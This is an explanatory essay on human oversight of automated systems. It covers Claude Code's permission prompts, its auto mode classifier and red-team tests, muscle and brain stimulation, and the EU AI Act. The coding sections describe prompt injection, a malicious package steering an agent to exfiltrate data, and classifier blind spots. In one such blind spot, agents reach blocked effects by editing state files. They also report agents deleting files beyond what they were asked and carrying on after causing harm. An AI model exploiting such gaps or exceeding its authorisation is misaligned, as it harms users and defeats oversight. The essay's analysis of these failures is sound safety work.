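A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. It can wait for an answer without endangering anyone, so a programmer can take as long as they like over each permission prompt. The difficulty is the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. Checking the roughly 40 actions in such a session would take about 20 minutes at 30 seconds each.

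In 2026, Anthropic moved much of this checking from the user to a second AI system. The company's own tests and several outside studies give some idea of how well users and the AI system each do it.

### From a request to a finished change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent's language model responds with a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file, edits it or runs a command. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in six products, where a single session can run to hundreds of rounds. The commands run with the developer's privileges, so the agent can usually delete anything the developer could.

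People can step in at several points. The agent can present a plan for approval before the work starts, and the harness can show permission prompts during it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code's earlier default was to read the project's files freely but ask before editing a file or running a command. A sandbox, set up in advance, confines commands to certain files and network connections so that the developer need not approve each one. Code review comes last, when someone reads the changed code before accepting it into the project.

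Someone reviewing the finished code cannot see everything the agent did along the way, such as opening a file of passwords. A permission prompt shows a command but not its effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent asks to build a project containing a malicious component. The prompt displays an ordinary build command, while the component reads the developer's private login key. Automatic filters that look for dangerous wording have the same weakness, because an agent that cannot use the standard delete command can delete a file with a line of Python. A sandbox restricts effects, but it cannot protect the files inside it, and it blocks so much legitimate work that some products offer to rerun a failed command outside it.

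Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40 per cent were unrecoverable. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People tend to publish their worst experiences, so these figures describe what failures look like but don't measure how often they happen.

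### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code when they still had to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience switched on automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the next stop. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong. In the terms used here, they had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

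The figures fit that reading, but an interruption is weak evidence that the user was watching continuously. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A person can notice most of these problems by glancing at the screen now and then. Interruptions may also have increased partly because users on automatic approval have to interrupt to stop an action they could otherwise have refused. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

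Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, and few people will watch for that long.

Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. Among businesses and developers who connected their own software to Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude Code made up for some of this by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help only when the model detects its own uncertainty, so they don't prevent actions in which it is wrongly confident.

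In autumn 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read the agent's permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee said that close review defeated the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

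About 77 per cent of the same people looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent did so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention if the prompt makes clear what the action will do, but one interviewee described approving an action expecting one thing and seeing the agent do another. Sixty-nine per cent said they interrupted or redirected the agent while it worked, and 52 per cent said they checked the result at the end. Many evidently do both, so the survey gives Anthropic's account some support, but it does not measure how closely anyone watches.

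*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did so more often than those who did not. Awareness of danger evidently isn't enough to keep people reading approval prompts closely, though heavy users may encounter both more incidents and more prompts.

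Both surveys rely on what developers say about themselves, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported from usage records that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans.

Most commands are harmless, so the first figure alone does not prove carelessness. If only 2 per cent deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but the two rejection rates measure different things. Developers often reject a plan simply because they want a different design, but they usually refuse a command because something looked wrong or dangerous. A plan also arrives once, in ordinary prose, while the developer is thinking about what they want.

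Anthropic's June study supports the same conclusion. A model read the transcripts and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Permission prompts require users to judge decisions about how to do the work, most of which they already leave to Claude.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people take less care as requests are repeated. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules to let some commands through, and many of these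 rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows practically anything. Without automated review, a large share of users would therefore have had hardly any review at all.

### People and software judging the same commands

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each proposed action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later release extended it to every plan.

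To support the change, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands.

Testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands and auto mode blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how many each caught alone, from which the whole overlap follows:

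| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6 per cent), six more than auto mode alone (89.0 per cent). Stopping those six would have required every tester to answer every prompt in their session.

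People were also least useful where the software failed. They refused only 5.2 per cent of the commands that auto mode let through, compared with 14.6 per cent of those it blocked. A second reviewer helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, but here people approved most of the commands that the software missed. The combined figure assumes that testers would have behaved the same with auto mode running. They might have relaxed, knowing software was also checking, or paid more attention if it had spared them the routine prompts.

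Early in a session, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5 per cent, while auto mode's refusal rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster than the others from the start.

Fatigue cannot explain the whole result, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated the effect of sending fewer requests to a reviewer who could handle 25 before tiring. When the software referred all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, and when it referred 64 per cent of the actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones did. But the simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action while fresh. If real reviewers catch only 17 per cent even when fresh, proposals to lighten their load can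 recover only a small part of what they miss.

### The limits of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer whose own database is at stake may read prompts more closely than a paid tester. But the developer will see prompts for months rather than an afternoon, and may pay less attention to them over time.

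The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic had earlier reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in ordinary use. At Gusto, one of its customers, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Those figures suggest that auto mode was selective in practice, but neither was measured on the 1,053 commands.

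Anthropic re-examined real user sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and developers may well prefer manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

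Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the system. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work, and auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo measured part of that improvement on attacks it had never shown to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable automated reviewer. But fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto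 mode adds.

Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automated review beats asking people to approve actions all day. But he noted that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and a person reading the prompt would have the same trouble. In response, he looked for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

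### A stress test with an 81 per cent miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in the spring, before Anthropic's August figures. They wrote 128 prompts for maintenance work on software systems. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which items the request covered, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something as it tried to carry out the requests. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95 per cent confidence interval: 73.8 to 87.4).

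Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17 per cent on ordinary use. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between that figure and the stress test's to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". Anthropic's 1,053 commands were like one that wipes a disk, which looks dangerous whoever asked for it. The stress test consisted of commands whose danger depends on what the user meant. For example, if a developer tells an agent to clear out old test servers without saying which ones count as old, deleting a particular server may be exactly what the developer wanted or a disaster, and the command alone does not show which.

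Auto mode's classifier also did not check edits to files inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8 per cent). When the command-line tool an agent expected was unavailable, the agent often achieved an equivalent effect by editing the files that record a system's state. On tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and resources, the miss rate reached 92.9 per cent.

The exemption is reasonable for source code, which a reviewer will probably read and version-control software can usually restore. It is riskier for a file that controls a running system. Anthropic strengthened the classifier between the spring and August, so the 81 per cent may not hold for later versions. But *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October comparison of approval systems, notes that file operations Claude Code already allows inside the working directory still skip the classifier.

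The results on the other 160 actions are more troubling because the classifier did examine those. It blocked 29.7 per cent of the unauthorised actions and 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones, so users could infer practically nothing from these blocks about whether the agent had exceeded its instructions.

To count misses, someone has to decide what the user had authorised, and people can disagree about that when a request is vague. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, one AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, each judging the same 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one 45. A stricter or looser standard would have changed the stress test's miss rate too.

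No people took the stress test, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. They might have, because a developer who gives a vague instruction knows what they meant by it, while the classifier has to infer it. Asking the developer would be most useful when an instruction is vague, if the software could recognise those cases.

### Better questions, advance rules and undoing

The 13.6 per cent catch rate is not necessarily a fixed limit on human review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, involving things such as email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and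 a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group with rules blocked about 40 per cent of unrequested actions, letting through 148 of 245. Yan reports that individual approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more, or roughly 60 per cent, and automated review 14.5 points more, or roughly 54 per cent. People who approved each action did about as well as the software, but they had only 18 requests to answer, and the prompts described everyday actions instead of technical commands. The percentages from the two experiments are not directly comparable because the tasks were so different, but Yan's result suggests that the number and wording of prompts strongly affect how many unrequested actions people catch.

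Rules set in advance did worst, which is surprising after the experience of electronic trading. The reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was already at work. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. A trading firm's exposure limit works because nobody has to decide again when the system reaches it. An "ask" rule still requires that decision, so safety depends on the person reading the prompt.

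Making actions reversible reduces the need to judge them beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can notice and undo its own mistakes. Agents corrected themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user.

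This moves review to the end of the task, when the person can look at the changes instead of a list of commands. Reviewing at the end cannot undo the leak of a password, so some actions still need to be blocked in advance. Developers seem to want a similar combination. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents that were confined, observable or reversible in more than half of their answers.

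### Who has the last word in auto mode

Auto mode takes routine decisions away from the user but leaves several ways to overrule it. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude can ask the user for permission. Some categories are stricter. For instance, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organisation's administrators can set the default for everyone or switch auto mode off. Anthropic decides what the classifier looks for and which mode new users start in, though customers can add their own prohibitions.

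A downloaded project cannot turn on auto mode through its own settings, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Otherwise an attacker could publish a project that relaxed the checks on itself.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In one incident inside the company, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic's advice calls for a person to review commands like these, but after weeks in auto mode that person will have had little recent practice at it. Engineers at Anthropic already report that their work is shifting towards managing AI systems. The later discussion of individual agency considers whether such work wears down the skills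 it depends on.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. Many people use those apps for work other than programming, where a mistake such as sending a message to the wrong person cannot be undone with version control. The company said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but its published figures, including those from the 1,053 testers, cover only Claude Code.

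## Muscle and brain stimulation: machines that act through the body

When a machine works through a person's own body, it is harder to tell who acted than when a file goes missing and a programmer can check a log to see whether the agent deleted it. Electrodes on the forearm can bend a finger before the person has time to react, and electrodes in the brain can change, from one minute to the next, how easily someone moves. These devices act too fast or too often for anyone to approve each pulse.

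People normally tell their own actions from things that happen to them by what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action. In philosophical theories, agency requires more than a feeling. The muscle experiments suggest why, since researchers can strengthen or weaken this feeling by shifting the timing of an electrical pulse by a tenth of a second.

### Two ways to measure the feeling

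The simplest measure is a direct rating that the person gives after each movement, typically from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). These ratings are easy to interpret, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that they may be influenced by demand characteristics, which are cues about the answer the researcher hopes for.

Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency. In a typical experiment, a person watches a clock hand that goes round in about two and a half seconds, presses a key whenever they like, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later. They report where the hand was when they pressed or when they heard the tone. Researchers compare these reports with trials in which the press or the tone came alone. When the press causes the tone, people tend to place the press too late and the tone too early, so the gap between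 them feels shorter than it was.

Researchers took this shortening as a sign of agency partly because the gap felt longer when a magnetic pulse to the brain moved the finger. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes this experiment, which was run by Patrick Haggard and colleagues.

Critics think binding mainly reflects a belief that one event caused the other. The shortening disappears when people believe that the press and the tone are unconnected. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites recent experiments that found comparable binding without any intended action. It argues that this explanation also fits the magnetic-pulse result, since a twitch triggered from outside does not seem to cause a tone. Klaffehn, Sellmann and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal binding as multisensory integration*,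 relate binding to the way the brain merges signals that belong together. The same merging makes a ventriloquist's voice seem to come from the dummy.

Nagai and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, provide data that bear on the dispute. They tested 48 people in three situations, each followed by a tone:

| What came before the tone | Judged later by | Tone judged earlier by |
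|---|---|---|
| The person pressed a switch | 36 ms | 86 ms |
| Muscle stimulation made the person's finger press it | 13 ms | 57 ms |
| A weak current tingled but moved nothing | 15 ms | 72 ms |

Only the voluntary press produced a statistically significant shift in the first column, which supports using that shift as a sign of intention. But the tone shifted strongly in every case. Together, the shifts in the two columns shortened the gap by 122 ms after a voluntary press and by 87 ms after a tingle that did nothing. The team suggests that people may have learned to use the tingle to predict the tone.

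In a second experiment, with 17 people, the two measures disagreed. Stimulation came at one of six delays after the person had started the movement, and helped to press the switch. Binding of the action was significant only at the 20 ms delay, but direct ratings were not significantly higher there than at the other five. The average shift was 23 ms both at that delay and when people pressed unaided and felt only a tingle, but in the unaided case it varied too much between people to be significant. Binding is evidently too noisy to show who caused a particular movement.

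### Moving a finger before its owner reacts

*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) used direct ratings of agency because people often pressed the screen themselves after the machine had tapped it with their finger. Intentional binding could therefore have reflected either movement.

In the first experiment, 12 people tapped a target with the ring finger as soon as it appeared, 50 times each. Unaided, they took 267 ms on average. A stimulator sent a pulse to the forearm muscle that bends the finger, at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling from the pulse. After each tap, they rated how far they had done it themselves.

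When the pulse coincided with the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 ms later, close to the person's own reaction, the rating was 6.81 but the machine saved no time. Between these extremes, ratings fell gradually as the machine acted earlier. The curve that best fitted everyone's answers, with the sign that matches the paper's graph, was

*sense of agency = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.017 × (time gained − 77.6))).*

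Agency here is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the time gained is how many milliseconds earlier the tap came than the person's usual reaction. On the curve, agency falls from 0.79 with no gain to 0.65 at 40 ms, 0.49 at 80 ms and 0.20 at 160 ms.

The team recommended a gain of 80 ms, roughly the halfway point, although people have already lost much of their sense of agency at that setting. To achieve the gain, the researchers started from a typical reaction time of 280 ms, subtracted the 80 ms and another 40 ms for the pulse to produce a tap, and triggered the stimulator 160 ms after the target appeared.

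A second experiment tested this timing on 12 new people. They rated it higher than stimulation that began as soon as the target appeared, but lower than movements they made themselves. This group was quicker, averaging 229 ms in practice, so by the same arithmetic a pulse at 160 ms would have gained them only about 30 ms.

A later study, *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021), supports a smaller figure. It repeated the first experiment with 18 people and a more precise touch sensor. With a gain of 40 ms, 15 of the 18 stayed above the halfway point. The researchers thought their better equipment probably explained the lower figure.

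The researchers then tested whether any of the gain in speed remained once the electrodes came off. Seventeen of the same people trained with three stimulation timings, each on a separate day. Each day, the participants did 60 stimulated taps in two blocks, and the researchers compared their unaided reactions before and after.

After training with the 40 ms gain, people were 8.1 ms faster on average. After training with stimulation that began at the same moment as the signal to tap, they were 3.9 ms faster, which was not significant. With stimulation that came after their own movement, they were 0.9 ms slower. Kasahara and colleagues concluded that feeling in control during training was key to keeping the speed. However, the difference between the 8.1 ms and 3.9 ms improvements was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that. It also measured reactions only minutes after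 training. The interviews give their explanation some support, because a few people said that being beaten by the machine every time made them want to stop trying.

### Feeling in control and being in control

One participant in the 2019 study said that when he rated his feeling of control a 7, he had not noticed the stimulator moving him. In many of those trials, the stimulator had moved his finger before he did.

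People also felt almost no control over some movements they intended. When stimulation began as soon as the target appeared, they were trying to tap and their finger did tap, but they rated these taps no higher, statistically, than taps the machine made while they deliberately relaxed. In the condition they rated higher, the only difference was that the pulse came 160 ms later.

A person can reasonably claim the assisted tap as their own action. They wanted to tap, had agreed to wear the device, and would have tapped a moment later anyway. A driver with power steering also says "I turned the wheel", although a motor supplied much of the force. This reasoning works for the 2019 experiments because they gave people nothing to choose, and the machine always did what the person was about to do.

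In *Whose Touch is This?*, Tajima and colleagues (2022) added a choice by having fifteen people touch one of two words, following instructions such as to pick the word "blue" when it was printed in red. Electrodes on both arms could make them touch either word, right or wrong, between 100 and 600 ms after the words appeared. Without stimulation, people took about 516 ms and got 77 per cent right.

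When the person and the machine pressed different answers, people's ratings of how much the action was their own depended on which of them had touched the screen first. They could tell when the machine had overruled them. When both pressed the same answer, people rated the action as more their own if the answer was correct, even when the timing was identical. They saw whether the answer was correct before they gave the rating, so they may have been judging the result as much as the movement. People who wear a device that is usually right may therefore overestimate their own part in its successes.

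### Letting the person start the movement

A stimulator with a fixed timer can't detect that someone has decided not to move. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) let the person's own muscle trigger the pulse. When someone starts to move, electrical activity appears in the muscle tens of milliseconds before the muscle produces measurable force. Their device detects this activity and stimulates the same muscle within 0.3 ms. Electrical stimulation makes a muscle contract faster than the nervous system normally does, so the movement the person began finishes earlier than it would have without the device.

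In the first section's terms, the device shortens only the time to act. The earlier method saved more time because it acted before the person had finished noticing and deciding.

Twelve people tapped about 23 ms faster with this device than without it (175 ms against 199). They then did a task in which a green light meant "tap" and a red light meant "don't". For comparison, the researchers also used a fixed timer, set to give about the same gain in speed. On red lights, people rated their control at 1.5 out of 7 with the timer, because their finger tapped whether they wanted it to or not, and at 6.1 with the muscle trigger. They responded correctly to 50 per cent of the lights with the timer and 89 per cent with the muscle trigger. The muscle trigger sometimes fired when the person had not meant to move.

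People rarely managed to resist the timed pulse, and one said "I just stopped paying attention". Bainbridge's plant operators similarly lost touch with the process, though over years rather than minutes.

Another method leaves even more of the action to the person. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) used magnetic pulses to prepare the brain to respond, but kept them too weak to cause movement. People kept more of their sense of agency than with muscle stimulation, but reacted only about 8 ms faster. That might matter to a sprinter, but a driver who needs two seconds to take over a car would hardly notice it.

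### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Muscle stimulators for speeding up reactions are still mostly laboratory devices, but deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, which causes slowness, stiffness and tremor. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin. A conventional stimulator delivers pulses at a constant strength until someone changes the setting, while an adaptive one adjusts the strength by itself.

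Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease follows a brain rhythm called beta, at roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, which the electrodes can record. Beta activity tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse, and it weakens as medication takes effect. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version in which a computer filtered the recording around each patient's own beta frequency and compared the signal's strength with a threshold. When the signal crossed the threshold, the stimulator raised its voltage over 250 ms to a level already known to work for the patient.

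*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes two modes in the system now in clinical use. With a single threshold, stimulation rises quickly to shorten long bursts of beta activity. With two thresholds, stimulation changes slowly as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off, increasing when beta activity goes above the upper threshold and decreasing when it falls below the lower one.

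Clinicians choose the mode, the thresholds, and the lowest and highest strength the device may use. In the slower mode, they also choose how long the signal must persist before the device responds, between 1.2 and 2 seconds, so that it does not react to a brief false reading. As in electronic trading, these limits are set in advance, but here a clinician fits them to one person and can revise them at the next appointment.

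Patients can influence the stimulation over a longer timescale. They often get a handheld controller that can switch the stimulator off or select another programme stored by the clinician. They cannot feel their beta activity, so they cannot judge a single adjustment, but they can notice that they have been stiff all afternoon and ask for different settings.

Medtronic (2025), the manufacturer, announced on 24 February 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its adaptive system, BrainSense. Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease* (2025) describes the trial behind the approval, in which 68 people who already had deep brain stimulation each tried different settings in random order without knowing which was active. However, *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that the comparisons between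 adaptive and continuous stimulation were unblinded. People who know they are receiving a new treatment often expect to feel better, which can affect both their symptoms and how they report them.

The same caution applies to *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a 2025 study of eight patients who spent two weeks on each kind of stimulation. As a group they reported greater well-being on adaptive stimulation, though only three of the eight clearly improved. Six chose to keep the adaptive kind. The researchers also found that electrical interference in the recording could make the device adjust to something other than the disease. A patient might feel the result but would need a clinician to examine the recordings and identify the cause.

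### Patients who felt more themselves, and less

Interviews with patients show aspects of agency that ratings of finger taps don't measure. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues in Paris published interviews with 29 people with Parkinson's disease, from before and after surgery for deep brain stimulation. Most could move much better afterwards, but about two thirds described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder and reported in 2017 that some felt it had made them more themselves.

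The two groups had different illnesses, so the contrast may have little to do with the stimulators. Feeling estranged also doesn't prove that the current altered someone's personality. A person who suddenly recovers after years of severe illness has to work out a new place in their marriage and job, and doctors often reduce medication that affects mood at the same time.

These patients had continuous stimulation, which stays the same until someone changes it. A patient with an adaptive device who feels unusually irritable one evening could reasonably wonder whether the device has just changed the stimulation. A record of its adjustments could help answer that. But if the device adapts well, the patient may have fewer bad hours and think about it less.

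Feeling in control and having control can diverge here too. A man who can now lift a cup without spilling it has gained control over his hand, even if he no longer quite recognises himself. He still chooses what to pick up, although the device controls when the current changes.

### A copilot that infers the goal

An AI copilot for a brain-computer interface comes closer to making that choice. The interface translates brain signals into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. Reading the signals through the scalp avoids surgery, but the signals are weak and control is often poor.

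In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee and colleagues combined such a system with software that infers what the user is trying to do and helps complete the movement. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted by Special Education Today, a participant with paralysis hit 3.9 times as many cursor targets with the copilot as without it. The participant also used a robotic arm to move blocks to new positions, which they could not do without help. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli, 2025), from the team's own university, reports that the task involved four blocks.

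The improvement is large, but it comes from one person with paralysis, and a fourfold gain is easier to achieve from a low starting point. Still, automation gave this person more control over the world, because without the copilot they had full authority over the arm but could not move a single block where it had to go.

In these tests, the researchers chose the targets and the blocks' destinations at random. Participants tried to steer towards these assigned goals, and the copilot inferred from the signals where each participant was heading. The researchers could therefore measure how often the participant and the copilot together reached the right place, but not how well the copilot would serve someone pursuing their own plan.

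At home, a copilot would have to guess among goals that nobody had specified. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* explains that copilots can help because many everyday actions follow predictable patterns. Relying on those patterns is risky when someone wants something unusual. Suppose a glass of water and a phone are side by side, and the user reaches for the glass nine times in ten. A copilot that always went for the glass would be right 90 per cent of the time while ignoring the user completely, and it would fail every time the user wanted the phone.

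Tajima and colleagues' results suggest that users would notice a clear conflict but might take credit when the copilot guessed right, so asking them whether they felt in control would not be enough. A better test would have users record their goal before each movement, including some unlikely goals. Researchers could then count how often the copilot reached the recorded goal, and how often the user stopped or redirected the arm when it was heading elsewhere.

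## The European Union's duty of human oversight

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, border control and access to services such as credit. Others qualify because they are products, or safety parts of products, that need outside approval under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

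Few systems in the earlier cases fall directly under this duty. The Act exempts military systems, and Annex III does not include share trading. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new technical rules under those laws. The duty mainly concerns decisions about people's jobs, loans or benefits. These decisions rarely have to be made within seconds, but a computer can produce thousands of them, so the volume limit matters more here than the time limit.

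### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the system has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

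Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here involve a hypothetical company that uses software to rank job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | In the recruitment office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | The recruiter knows that the software handles foreign qualifications badly, and notices when every applicant from one university scores zero. |
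| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that seeing the ranking first will colour how she reads an application. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 compares an applicant with the others and is not an 80 per cent chance of success. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She invites an applicant whom the software ranked last. |
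| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She halts the process before any rejections go out. |

None of this requires a person to approve each result, so someone on the loop could satisfy it. Limits set in advance also count as oversight. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces an explanatory passage that mentions built-in constraints the system itself cannot override.

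Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but not how often they must succeed. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of the dangers were no more careful. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision, although a court could conclude that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at three seconds per case.

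Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. If each of them accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept one false match in a hundred. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the rule probably stops fewer false matches than this calculation suggests.

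The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the second check where people need it most.

### Who designs the oversight and who staffs it

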